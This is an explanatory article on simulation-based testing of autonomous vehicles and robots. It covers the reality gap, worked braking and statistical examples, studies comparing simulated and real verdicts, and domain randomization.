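# Simulation-based validation and the sim-to-real gap in testing autonomous systems

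## What does a simulator assume about the world?

Simulation-based testing is a way to evaluate an autonomous system, such as a robot or vehicle, by running it in a simulator, a computer program that stands in for its surroundings. The simulator computes what the system senses and the effects of its actions. Makers of self-driving cars, drones, industrial robots and spacecraft use simulators to train their systems and find faults in them, and some give the results to regulators as evidence of safety.

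Developers test autonomous systems in simulation mostly because real trials are slow and can hurt people. A simulator can run the same near-collision thousands of times with small changes. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can mean collecting evidence again.

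A simulator contains only what somebody put into it, and its results can differ from what happens in the same situation in reality. Engineers call this difference the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. In the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) say that no perfect simulator exists. They treat the gap as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical mechanism that the simulation reproduces badly or leaves out.

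### The parts of a simulator

A simulated test runs as a loop. It begins with a starting state, which includes the position and speed of every object in the scene. A sensor model turns that state into the readings that the system under test (the robot or driving software being judged) would receive. The system responds with an action, such as a command to brake. A transition rule, usually a physics engine, computes the next state from the current state and the action, and the loop repeats, often many times per simulated second.

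Every part of a simulation-based test is an assumption. In the notation of Aljalbout and colleagues, s_t is the state at time t, a_t the action and z_t the sensor reading. The real world has a transition rule T_r(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) and an observation model O_r(z_t | s_t), which the simulator approximates with T_s and O_s. Other road users or bystanders need a model of their own, and somebody has to choose which situations to run and what counts as a pass.

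The starting state includes the quantities that the simulator's designers believe matter. A simulated car may have a value for speed but none for tyre wear or brake temperature. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators often overlook wear and heat, among other effects.

Transition rules simplify physics so that the program runs fast enough. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, though real robot arms bend and vibrate under load. Simulators also rarely model batteries. A motor's torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under heavy load and as the battery ages, so a manoeuvre that needs sudden full torque may work in simulation but fail on the real robot.

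The sensor model matters as much as the physics. *RECAST* (2026) tested one driving planner, the software that chooses a car's path, and changed only how the other vehicles were drawn in the simulated camera images. The vehicles' sizes and positions came from the same source each time, yet the safety and progress results differed. A collision in such a test may therefore result from a badly drawn car rather than a fault in the planner.

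To simulate other road users, testers can replay recorded movements or use a model that reacts. A replayed driver will not brake when the test car cuts in, while a reactive one will, but its response depends on a theory of how people drive. Simulated humans typically follow preset motions with a few basic responses. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used reactive traffic for training but replayed traffic for testing, so that errors in the traffic model would not mix with errors in the system under test. This allows a clean comparison between systems, but the score then describes driving among vehicles that cannot respond.

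The choice of scenarios is another assumption. A scenario describes a road, the weather, and other road users and their movements over a stretch of time. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. Its developer states the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which it is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD limits what testers must cover but doesn't specify how often each condition should come up. A car that passes every dry-road scenario and fails every wet one would score 99% on a test set with 1% wet roads and 70% on a set with 30%, though both sets lie inside an ODD that includes rain.

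The pass criterion is the easiest assumption to miss, because it looks like a neutral measurement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure as any violation of the specification, the written description of what the system should do. Behaviour that the specification doesn't rule out therefore can't count as a failure. If the specification mentions only collisions, a car passes even if it stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian or never moves at all.

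### A braking example

A car's stopping distance shows how much can hang on a single number. It is

d = v·t + v²/(2µg)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, µ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². During the delay the car covers v·t at full speed. After that, friction can slow it by at most µg, and setting the car's kinetic energy equal to the work done by friction gives the remaining term. The car's mass cancels out.

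Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards an obstacle 25 m ahead, with a delay of 0.3 s before it brakes. If the simulator assumes a friction coefficient of µ = 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the car travels 4.5 m during the delay and 16.4 m while braking. It stops after 20.9 m, about 4 m short of the obstacle, and the software passes the test. On a wet road with µ = 0.4, the same car with the same software needs 33.2 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

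Errors in other parts of the simulator can also change the result from a stop to a collision. On the dry road, a delay of 0.6 s instead of 0.3 s increases the stopping distance to 25.4 m, and a starting speed of 17 m/s increases it to 26.1 m. Both exceed the 25 m at which the simulated camera detects the obstacle. If the real camera detects it only at 20 m, the car hits it even on dry asphalt. Not every error changes the result, however. If the real road has µ = 0.6, the simulator's friction value is wrong, but the car still stops in 23.6 m.

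Lambertenghi and colleagues name the two ways a simulator can mislead a tester. False confidence is a pass in simulation where the real system would fail, as with the wet road above. A false alarm is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality, as would happen if a tester set µ to 0.4 for a road that is always dry. False alarms lead engineers to waste effort on faults in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass. A tester can reduce it by making the simulator pessimistic, but this causes more false alarms and might lead to a car that brakes hard unnecessarily.

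### Replay, closed loops and real hardware

The braking test works only because braking changes what happens next. Engineers call a test closed-loop when the system's actions affect what it senses afterwards. In open-loop testing, or replay, the software processes a fixed recording that its commands, such as braking, cannot change. The tester then compares the software's output with what the human driver did.

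Replay has the advantage of using real images, but the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that it scores the software only in situations that a competent driver got into. On the road, a system that drifts slightly to the left would soon be in a position that no recording contains. Replay also penalises sensible manoeuvres that differ from the recorded one.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares driving planners before and after optimisation. Qwen-Drive's open-loop score improved slightly, but in closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic its composite driving score fell from 0.766 to 0.408 and its collisions rose from 13 to 57. Another planner, NoRD, kept its gain in a closed loop, so a better open-loop score does not by itself predict worse driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop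 Driving?* (2026) cites work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures rose and fell together in a regular way within one family of designs. The relationship did not hold across different designs, which makes it harder to use open-loop tests to choose between competing systems.

Replay can also hide differences in how planners behave. In *WorkIng* (2026), a set of driving tests in highway work zones, two planners had nearly equal closed-loop scores but traded progress along the route against safety differently. Replay could not have shown this, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. *WorkIng* ran closed-loop tests only in its synthetic scenes, because its real-world recordings cannot react to the car.

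A series of mixed tests between pure simulation and the open road replaces simulated components with real ones. In the earliest, model-in-the-loop testing, even the driving logic is a computational model. Each later step removes some assumptions, as the braking example shows.

| Type of test | What is real | What remains of the braking assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Delay, friction and detection distance are all inputs |
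| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also physical hardware, such as the control computer | That hardware contributes its true delay; friction and the obstacle are still inputs |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical vehicle, in partly or wholly virtual surroundings | On a test track, brakes and tyres act on a real surface, though only the surface of that track on that day |
| Mixed reality | Physical driving, with virtual road users or other stimuli added | Grip can be real; the obstacle and its appearance to the sensors are not |
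| Public road | Everything | None, but the tester cannot safely stage the collision or repeat it exactly |

Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the labels for test setups do not specify which components are simulated. A test with a real car, for example, can still include a simulated pedestrian. They propose stating separately whether each of six components is simulated: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localization (the estimate of the vehicle's own position), actuation, and the control computer with its software.

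### Verification, validation and the limits of proof

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification is right for the world in which the system will work. The braking software might always meet the specification "from 15 m/s, stop within 25 m on any surface with friction of 0.7 or more". Engineers would still need to check whether the roads in its ODD have that much friction, which a million simulated runs at µ = 0.7 would not show.

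Brian Cantwell Smith described this problem in general form in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The paper begins with an incident on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the warning discounted it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

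Smith asked whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the mistake. He answered using a diagram with three boxes: the program, the world, and a model between them. Programmers write a program in terms of a model, which must leave out some features of the world because a description that kept them all would be unusable. The program's actions, however, take place in the world with all its features. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification, which uses the same model as the program. The proof therefore relates two descriptions and doesn't show whether the model fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to call it a proof of "relative consistency" and give up the word "correctness".

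Smith gave a small example of how a program can be proved correct and still not do what the programmer wanted. The programmer specifies that, given a number C, the program must return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, it may then return −1 and −14. The fault in this example is in the specification, but at Thule it was in the model, which omitted the moon. Smith saw no reason to think that writing a formal specification would have made anyone think of the moon.

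Smith applied the same reasoning to simulation. Simulations, he wrote, "don't test the relationship between the model and world", because they consist of models. Specialists in software safety later reached similar conclusions about proof. Nancy Leveson, quoted by the computing history blogger egdaylight, stated that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) likewise starts from the point that verifying a system that acts in the real world requires a model of its environment.

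The argument is sound as far as it goes, but simulation has more value than Smith's sentence suggests. His diagram has one model, whereas testing a self-driving car involves at least two, one in the driving software and one in the simulator. A clash between them can expose a mistake in either if different people built them from different data, but models built by the same team may well share an omission. Engineers can also measure friction on real roads and correct the simulator to match. This tests the simulator's model against the world, but it is separate from running the car in the simulator afterwards. Smith thought proofs were useful because trying to construct one often reveals errors. He considered a record of reliable service in the intended setting a better reason for trust, and observed that a missile-defence system could never acquire one.

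### Evolutionary robotics and the origin of the term

Roboticists met the problem in practice in the early 1990s. Researchers in evolutionary robotics used computers to generate many candidate robot controllers, score each on a task, and breed new ones from the best. This took far too many trials for a real robot, so they turned to simulation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones, because "it is very hard to simulate the actual dynamics of the real world".

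In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how noise in a simulator affects the match between simulated and real behaviour. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors, and fitted their simulator to measurements from the real machine. They then evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for approaching a lamp, with no random noise in the simulated sensors and motors, with noise at the level they had measured, and with twice that level. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

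Measured noise gave the closest match, with average scores of 8 for obstacle avoidance and 7.8 for light seeking. Without noise the averages were 6.2 and 5.6, and with double noise they were 6.8 and 5.4. The researchers scored by eye, and they conceded that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. One controller from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and it hit things because the controller was blind on one side. A controller from the double-noise simulator depended on the extra noise to push both light sensors over a threshold at once. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

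That second failure goes against earlier advice. The review *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) reports that Grefenstette and colleagues had found it better to simulate too much noise than too little, because excess noise encourages more general solutions. The Khepera results suggest that constant excess noise is another false regularity that a controller can exploit. Evolution also exploits cruder faults. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) traces the phrase "reality gap" to the Khepera paper and a later one by Jakobi. It reports that simulated robots commonly "explode", breaking their own joints, because this makes the main body travel at high speed.

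In that later paper, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed a way to work with a poor simulator. The designer first picks a "base set" of real interactions that suffice for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals, and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulator is an "implementation aspect", included only because the program needs some value there. The designer changes every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, so that no controller can score reliably by depending on it. The designer also varies the base set slightly, which favours controllers that tolerate modest errors. The variation has to come between trials because a controller can come to depend on noise that is present throughout every trial, as the jittering robot had shown.

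Jakobi tried this on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. It moved the virtual robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another. Where the wall behind the robot differed from a real junction, the simulated sensors returned high, low or random values, depending on the trial. Evolving the controller took about four hours on a workstation, compared with an estimated 17 months on a real robot. The controller made the correct turn in all 60 real trials, across corridors of three widths.

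The method is a forerunner of domain randomization, the now common practice of training across many simulators with randomly varied physics or appearance. It shapes the policy, the learned rule that maps what a system senses to what it does. Applied to the braking car, it would vary µ between trials so that only policies that leave enough room to stop on a wet road score well. But someone must first think of varying µ. Jakobi considered finding the implementation aspects the hardest part of making them unreliable, because most are by-products of modelling and can be "subtle and hard to spot".

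## Where does the gap come from, and how is it measured?

Engineers can look for a simulator's hidden assumptions by checking it one component at a time. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a test setup in terms of six components, each of which can introduce its own errors.

### Errors in each component

The scene is the road with its surroundings and weather. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a simulated copy of a test site in Concord, California, from laser scans that captured the bumps and cracks in the road. The simulated car still turned more sharply at an intersection than the real one. The researchers suspected that the simulator did not reproduce the effect of driving slightly uphill.

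Actors are the other road users. As Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or along recorded paths. One rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, computes how a driver follows the car in front. Such rules reproduce overall traffic patterns but not the full range of individual driving. For example, a simulated motorway might match the average flow of a real one but have no drivers who are slow to brake.

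Perception covers the sensors and the readings they produce. A real depth camera becomes less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects. Aljalbout and colleagues say that many simulators instead add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with the same spread to every reading. A robot that learned to grasp objects using their clean simulated edges may fumble real ones.

Localization can go wrong when satellite signals bounce off buildings and reach the receiver late, which shifts the estimated position. Simulators often leave this effect out. In their 2026 mapping of 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only seven that investigated localization, and none that treated it as the main aspect of the gap.

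One source of the gap is actuation, the step from commands to motion. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent the same steering commands to a small self-driving car and its simulated copy. The real car's left turns had a radius of 1.79 m, and the simulated car's were 0.81 m tighter. For right turns, the radii differed by only 0.16 m. The researchers think the simulated car's steering was probably based on measurements of right turns.

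The sixth component is the control computer with its software, where timing matters most. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, connected a pedestrian-warning system to a simulator that sent it data every 40 milliseconds. The receiving program was too slow and lost about one message in five, so some intervals between readings doubled to 80 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.6 m. Borg's team ran every scenario in that simulator 20 times and used the most frequent result, which kept the lost messages from affecting its findings.

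Simulators also advance time in steps, which creates an error even when every physical quantity is right. If a simple program moves the braking car at its old speed for a whole step and only then reduces the speed, the car always moves slightly too fast. With steps of 0.1 s and a starting speed of 15 m/s, it travels about 0.75 m too far before it stops (half of 15 × 0.1). A program that reduces the speed first stops the car too early by about the same distance. Shorter steps shrink the error but need more computing time.

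### From an error to a wrong verdict

Because some errors leave a test result unchanged, as in the braking example, Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap between two environments from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's scores in them. They define the part of the reality gap that comes from physics as

G_dyn = E[ D( T_s(· | s, a) ‖ T_r(· | s, a) ) ]

where T_s and T_r are again the simulated and real transition rules, D is some measure of how far apart their predictions are, and E is the average over the states s and actions a that occur in the real world. A similar formula compares sensor readings. The performance gap of a policy π is

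G_perf(π) = | J_s(π) − J_r(π) |

where J_s and J_r are the policy's expected scores in simulation and in reality. A car that always leaves a long braking distance may have almost no performance gap in a simulator with the wrong friction, while a car that brakes at the last moment has a large one.

Simulation and reality can disagree on individual tests even when the performance gap is zero. Suppose a car passes 80 of 100 scenarios in simulation and 80 of the same 100 on the road. If it passes on the road all 20 scenarios that it failed in simulation, but fails 20 others, the two scores match but 40 pass/fail results differ. Twenty of those are cases of false confidence, where the car passes in simulation but fails on the road.

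Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how a discrepancy between simulation and reality can change how the system drives, which can then change the test verdict. They want researchers to test each step, since more realistic images, for example, may leave the driving unchanged.

In their mapping, only 34 of the 235 studies measure the end of that chain by reporting safety outcomes such as collisions. The most common measurements, in 107 studies, compare sensor data or the performance of perception software. Overall, 132 studies (56%) measure the gap and 179 (76%) try to reduce it, with 76 doing both. The mapping drew its studies from 4,195 search results and was limited to peer-reviewed work in English since 2018.

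The studies also differ in the reference that researchers compared their results with. In 55 studies, the reference had a real scene, real sensing and real control, and 50 of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. Another 49 used real scenes and sensor data but no vehicle control. Fourteen compared one simulation with another, and 40 had no reference.

A study can use real data without showing that simulated and real tests reach the same verdict. For example, researchers might show that an object detector works equally well on simulated images and on a recording from a real street, but that supports a claim about the detector, not about closed-loop driving. Improving one part of a simulator also doesn't settle the effect of the others, since simulated pedestrians may behave unrealistically even if the simulated sensors are perfect. Researchers often show that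 their method beats an uncorrected simulator, but the remaining gap may still be too large for the decision at hand.

### A small car in four kinds of test

A 2025 Munich study by Lambertenghi and colleagues compared test verdicts for a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor. The car drove on indoor tracks, where a motion-capture system recorded its position. The team ran the same scenarios in four setups: pure simulation, the real car receiving simulated sensor data (vehicle-in-the-loop), the real car with virtual obstacles inserted into its sensor data (mixed reality), and a fully real test.

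The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network trained on 50 laps of real driving to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system used the depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. In the easy scenario, the obstacles stood on straight sections. In the hard scenario, one obstacle stood on a turn and another just after it. A third scenario used a different room with an unfamiliar background. They counted a failure when the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

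| Driving system and scenario | Fully real | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
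| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation missed the end-to-end system's failures in the new room, yet the same system failed every simulated run on the hard track, which it could drive in reality. Adding a safety margin by making the simulator harsher might have exposed the failures in the new room, but it would not have corrected the false alarm on the hard track.

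The vehicle-in-the-loop results show why including a real component in a test doesn't guarantee a realistic result. Using the physical car removed almost all of the steering error described above, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the hard track because its camera images came from the simulator.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed its perception software and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs. The real failures therefore came from perception errors that did not occur with the simulated sensor. The distance between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m, so the remaining errors in the simulated car's motion mattered little here.

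Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, partly because only the obstacles were virtual. Most of what the sensors picked up was real, including the unfamiliar room. The numbers are also small, so the exact match at 4 of 8 is partly luck, and 2 of 8 is not clearly different from 4 of 8. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between zero and five failures in five runs, however. The researchers say the gap may have been larger because their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic. They expect similar problems with full-size cars, but to a different degree.

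### Simulated verdicts on a test track

Fremont and colleagues did a comparable test with a full-size car, a 2018 Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated, and then walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they waited. They called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, because the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre.

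They simulated 1,294 combinations, of which about 2% were unsafe. They then tested seven of these on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day on about 25 runs. At that rate, the team could not have tested all 1,294 cases on the track.

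The cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. The cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs. The exception was one of the near-unsafe cases, where the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m in one track run.

These fractions are predictive values, like those of a medical test. They estimate how often a simulated failure or pass is reproduced in reality. The samples are small. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would stretch from 24% to 91% for the simulated failures and from 68% to nearly 100% for the passes. Repeated runs of the same case are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The fractions also don't apply to all 1,294 cases, because the researchers picked the seven deliberately. The experiment does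 support using simulation to choose track tests, since unsafe runs were far more common among the cases that simulation had marked as unsafe.

The track runs also varied a lot. In one case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. Some of this variation came from the test equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track.

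The researchers compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest mismatch between two timed paths and counts a metre and a second equally. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units. The five simulations of a single run, which should have been identical, differed from each other by 1 to 4 units. They concluded that the simulation was good enough to suggest useful tests but too inaccurate, by itself, to guarantee anything about the real car.

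### When simulators disagree

Real trials are expensive, so a tester might compare two simulators instead. Borg and colleagues tested their pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They made the scenes as alike as they could, with a straight road and no buildings or shadows. In each simulator, a search algorithm generated 400 scenarios in which the car came dangerously close to a pedestrian. The team counted a violation when the warning system failed to detect the pedestrian.

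Violations occurred at similar rates in the two simulators, in 57% of the PreScan scenarios and 59% of the Pro-SiVIC ones, but many of the verdicts changed when the team ran each scenario in the other simulator. Of the 229 violations from PreScan, only 78 (34%) also occurred in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and in 45 the system detected the pedestrian. Of the 236 violations from Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) also occurred in PreScan. The only clear conclusion that held in both simulators was that the warning system failed at speeds of 72 km/h or more.

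The search algorithm may explain part of this. It looks for the combination of speeds and positions that brings the car closest to the pedestrian in one simulator, so a slight difference in how the car or the pedestrian moves in another simulator can undo the near-collision. The simulators might agree more often on scenarios not selected this way. The experiment used no real car, so it doesn't show which simulator was closer to reality.

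Some researchers use disagreement between simulators to filter results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that tests on which two simulators agree should be more reliable than those on which they disagree. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested this idea on lane-keeping software and found that two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. However, those failures occurred in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a small car, rather than in the physical car. Two simulators can also agree and both be wrong if they leave out the same thing.

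Results can also vary between runs of the same simulator. In principle, a program that starts from the same state with the same random numbers should give the same result every time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as reasons why it often doesn't. In the repeated simulations by Fremont's team, the simulator itself was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

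Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without being changed. Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and removed them from its data.

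Discarding flaky tests makes a dataset tidier but may remove the scenarios closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Flakiness also makes the reality gap harder to measure. If a car fails a scenario in one simulated run out of five, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time. Two runs in the same simulator will give different verdicts 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A tester who compares one simulated run with one real run could mistake this variation for a difference between simulation and reality.

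### Correlation and ranking

Developers often only need to know which of several policies is best. A simulator can tell them this even if every score is wrong, as long as the policies that do better in reality also score higher in simulation. In 2020, Kadian and colleagues proposed a sim-to-real correlation coefficient to measure this for robot navigation. They ran a set of policies in simulation and on a real robot, then calculated how closely the two lists of scores rose and fell together. A coefficient of 1 means that the simulated and real scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

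If a simulator adds 20 percentage points to every policy's real success rate, the simulated and real rates have a correlation of 1. Researchers can use that simulator to choose between policies, but it is dangerous to rely on it when deciding whether the chosen policy is safe enough. The correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include, as an invented example shows.

| Policy | Success in reality | Success in simulation |
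|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 85% |
| C | 30% | 40% |

The high correlation across all three policies, 0.92, comes almost entirely from the easy distinction between C and the other two. Without C, the correlation is −1, and a developer who trusted the simulator would choose B over the better policy A.

SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks from 2024, added a measure of such ranking errors called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the evaluator finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in success between them. The score is the average of these values over all policies, and lower is better. In the example, A and B each have a violation of 10 points and C has none, so the score is 6.7 points. The measure ignores swaps between policies that perform equally well in reality, since choosing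 the wrong one does no harm.

Comparisons of success rates are still common for newer simulators, including *Physical Canvas* (2026), which learns from data to predict what a robot will see and feel. Like the correlation, these comparisons use only each policy's overall success rate, so they don't show whether a policy fails in the same situations in simulation and in reality.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

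More recent methods use real trials to estimate the simulator's error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents one called SureSim for robots that handle objects. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many predictions with a few real measurements. The tester runs a policy in many simulated environments, then repeats a random sample of those runs in reality. Comparing each real run with its simulated counterpart shows whether the simulator's prediction was right.

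In its simplest form, the corrected success rate is

corrected rate = (average of all simulated results) + (average of real minus simulated results in the pairs)

Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 39 times in reality, and the six trials with different outcomes are all successes in simulation and failures in reality. The average difference is (39 − 45)/50, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 92 − 12 = 80%.

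The uncertainty of this estimate depends mostly on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the difference is −1 in six pairs and 0 in the other 44. Its variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, 0.12 − 0.12² = 0.1056. The variance of the simulated results is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is

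√(0.1056/50 + 0.0736/1000) = 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone would give a success rate of 78% with a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/50), or 5.9 points. The tester would need nearly 80 real trials to match the corrected estimate, so the simulator has saved about 30.

The simulated runs alone would have been badly misleading. Their standard error is only 0.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 94%, while the corrected interval is about 71% to 89%. Adding more simulated runs would hardly help. Even a million would leave the corrected estimate's standard error at 4.6 points, because the remaining error comes from having only 50 pairs.

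The benefit disappears if the simulator's errors are less consistent. Suppose ten pairs disagree instead of six. In eight, the simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails, and in two the reverse happens. The totals are still 45 and 39, and the corrected rate is still 80%. But the variance of the differences rises to 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856, and the standard error rises to 6.2 points, which is worse than the 5.9 points from the real trials alone.

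Testers can limit the damage by giving the simulator less weight. In the control variates method, they multiply the simulated results by a factor that depends on how closely those results follow the real ones in the pairs. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe Sim2Val, a driving-test method that combines control variates with paired measurements. In the example with ten disagreements, the best factor is about 0.42, which reduces the standard error to 5.6 points, barely better than ignoring the simulator.

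These corrections apply only to the kind of situations the tester drew the pairs from. If an engineer chooses the 50 easiest environments for the real trials, the correction will be too small. Even random pairs can miss rare failures. If a robot fails once in 10,000 real runs and the simulator never reproduces that failure, 50 pairs will almost certainly show no disagreement. The formula would then add no correction and no uncertainty from the pairs, although 50 matching results are compatible with a disagreement rate of nearly 6%.

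## Does training in randomized simulators close the gap?

A few real trials can correct a simulated score, but they don't improve the robot. Developers can also allow for a simulator's errors during training. With domain randomization, they vary the simulator at random, as Jakobi did, and hope the real world will resemble some of the versions closely enough.

### How domain randomization works

Engineers usually start by matching the simulator to the real robot as closely as they can. They then choose parameters whose values might still be wrong, such as masses, friction or delays, and set a range for each. At the start of each training episode (one attempt at the task), the program draws a new random value for each of these parameters from its range. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward across these episodes.

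Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, give the quantity that training maximises. With ξ for the list of parameters, it is

J(π) = E_{ξ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,ξ)} [ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] ]

where ρ is the distribution from which the program draws the parameters, τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and r is the reward at each step. The inner average covers chance events within one simulator, and the outer average covers all the simulators that the program might draw.

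Because J is an average, a policy can score well and still fail in part of the range. Suppose the friction coefficient µ is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 0.9, and the car from the braking example reacts 25 m before the obstacle. It stops in time if µ is at least 0.56, which is true of 85% of draws. Whether further training prevents collisions in the other 15% depends on how heavily the reward penalises a collision compared with braking early.

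### Randomized images and randomized physics

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized what a camera sees. They trained a neural network on crude simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single picture. The images had random colours, gradients and checker patterns on every surface. The lights, the camera position and the number of other objects on the table (zero to ten) also varied. On 480 real photographs the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

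The network performed poorly on a kind of variation missing from its training. When the researchers trained it without other objects on the table, its error on real scenes that contained them rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. The error hardly changed on scenes with the object alone on the table, so testing only on those scenes would not have revealed the problem.

Peng and colleagues randomized the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its default value. They did little calibration, and the same commands moved the real and simulated arms along clearly different paths.

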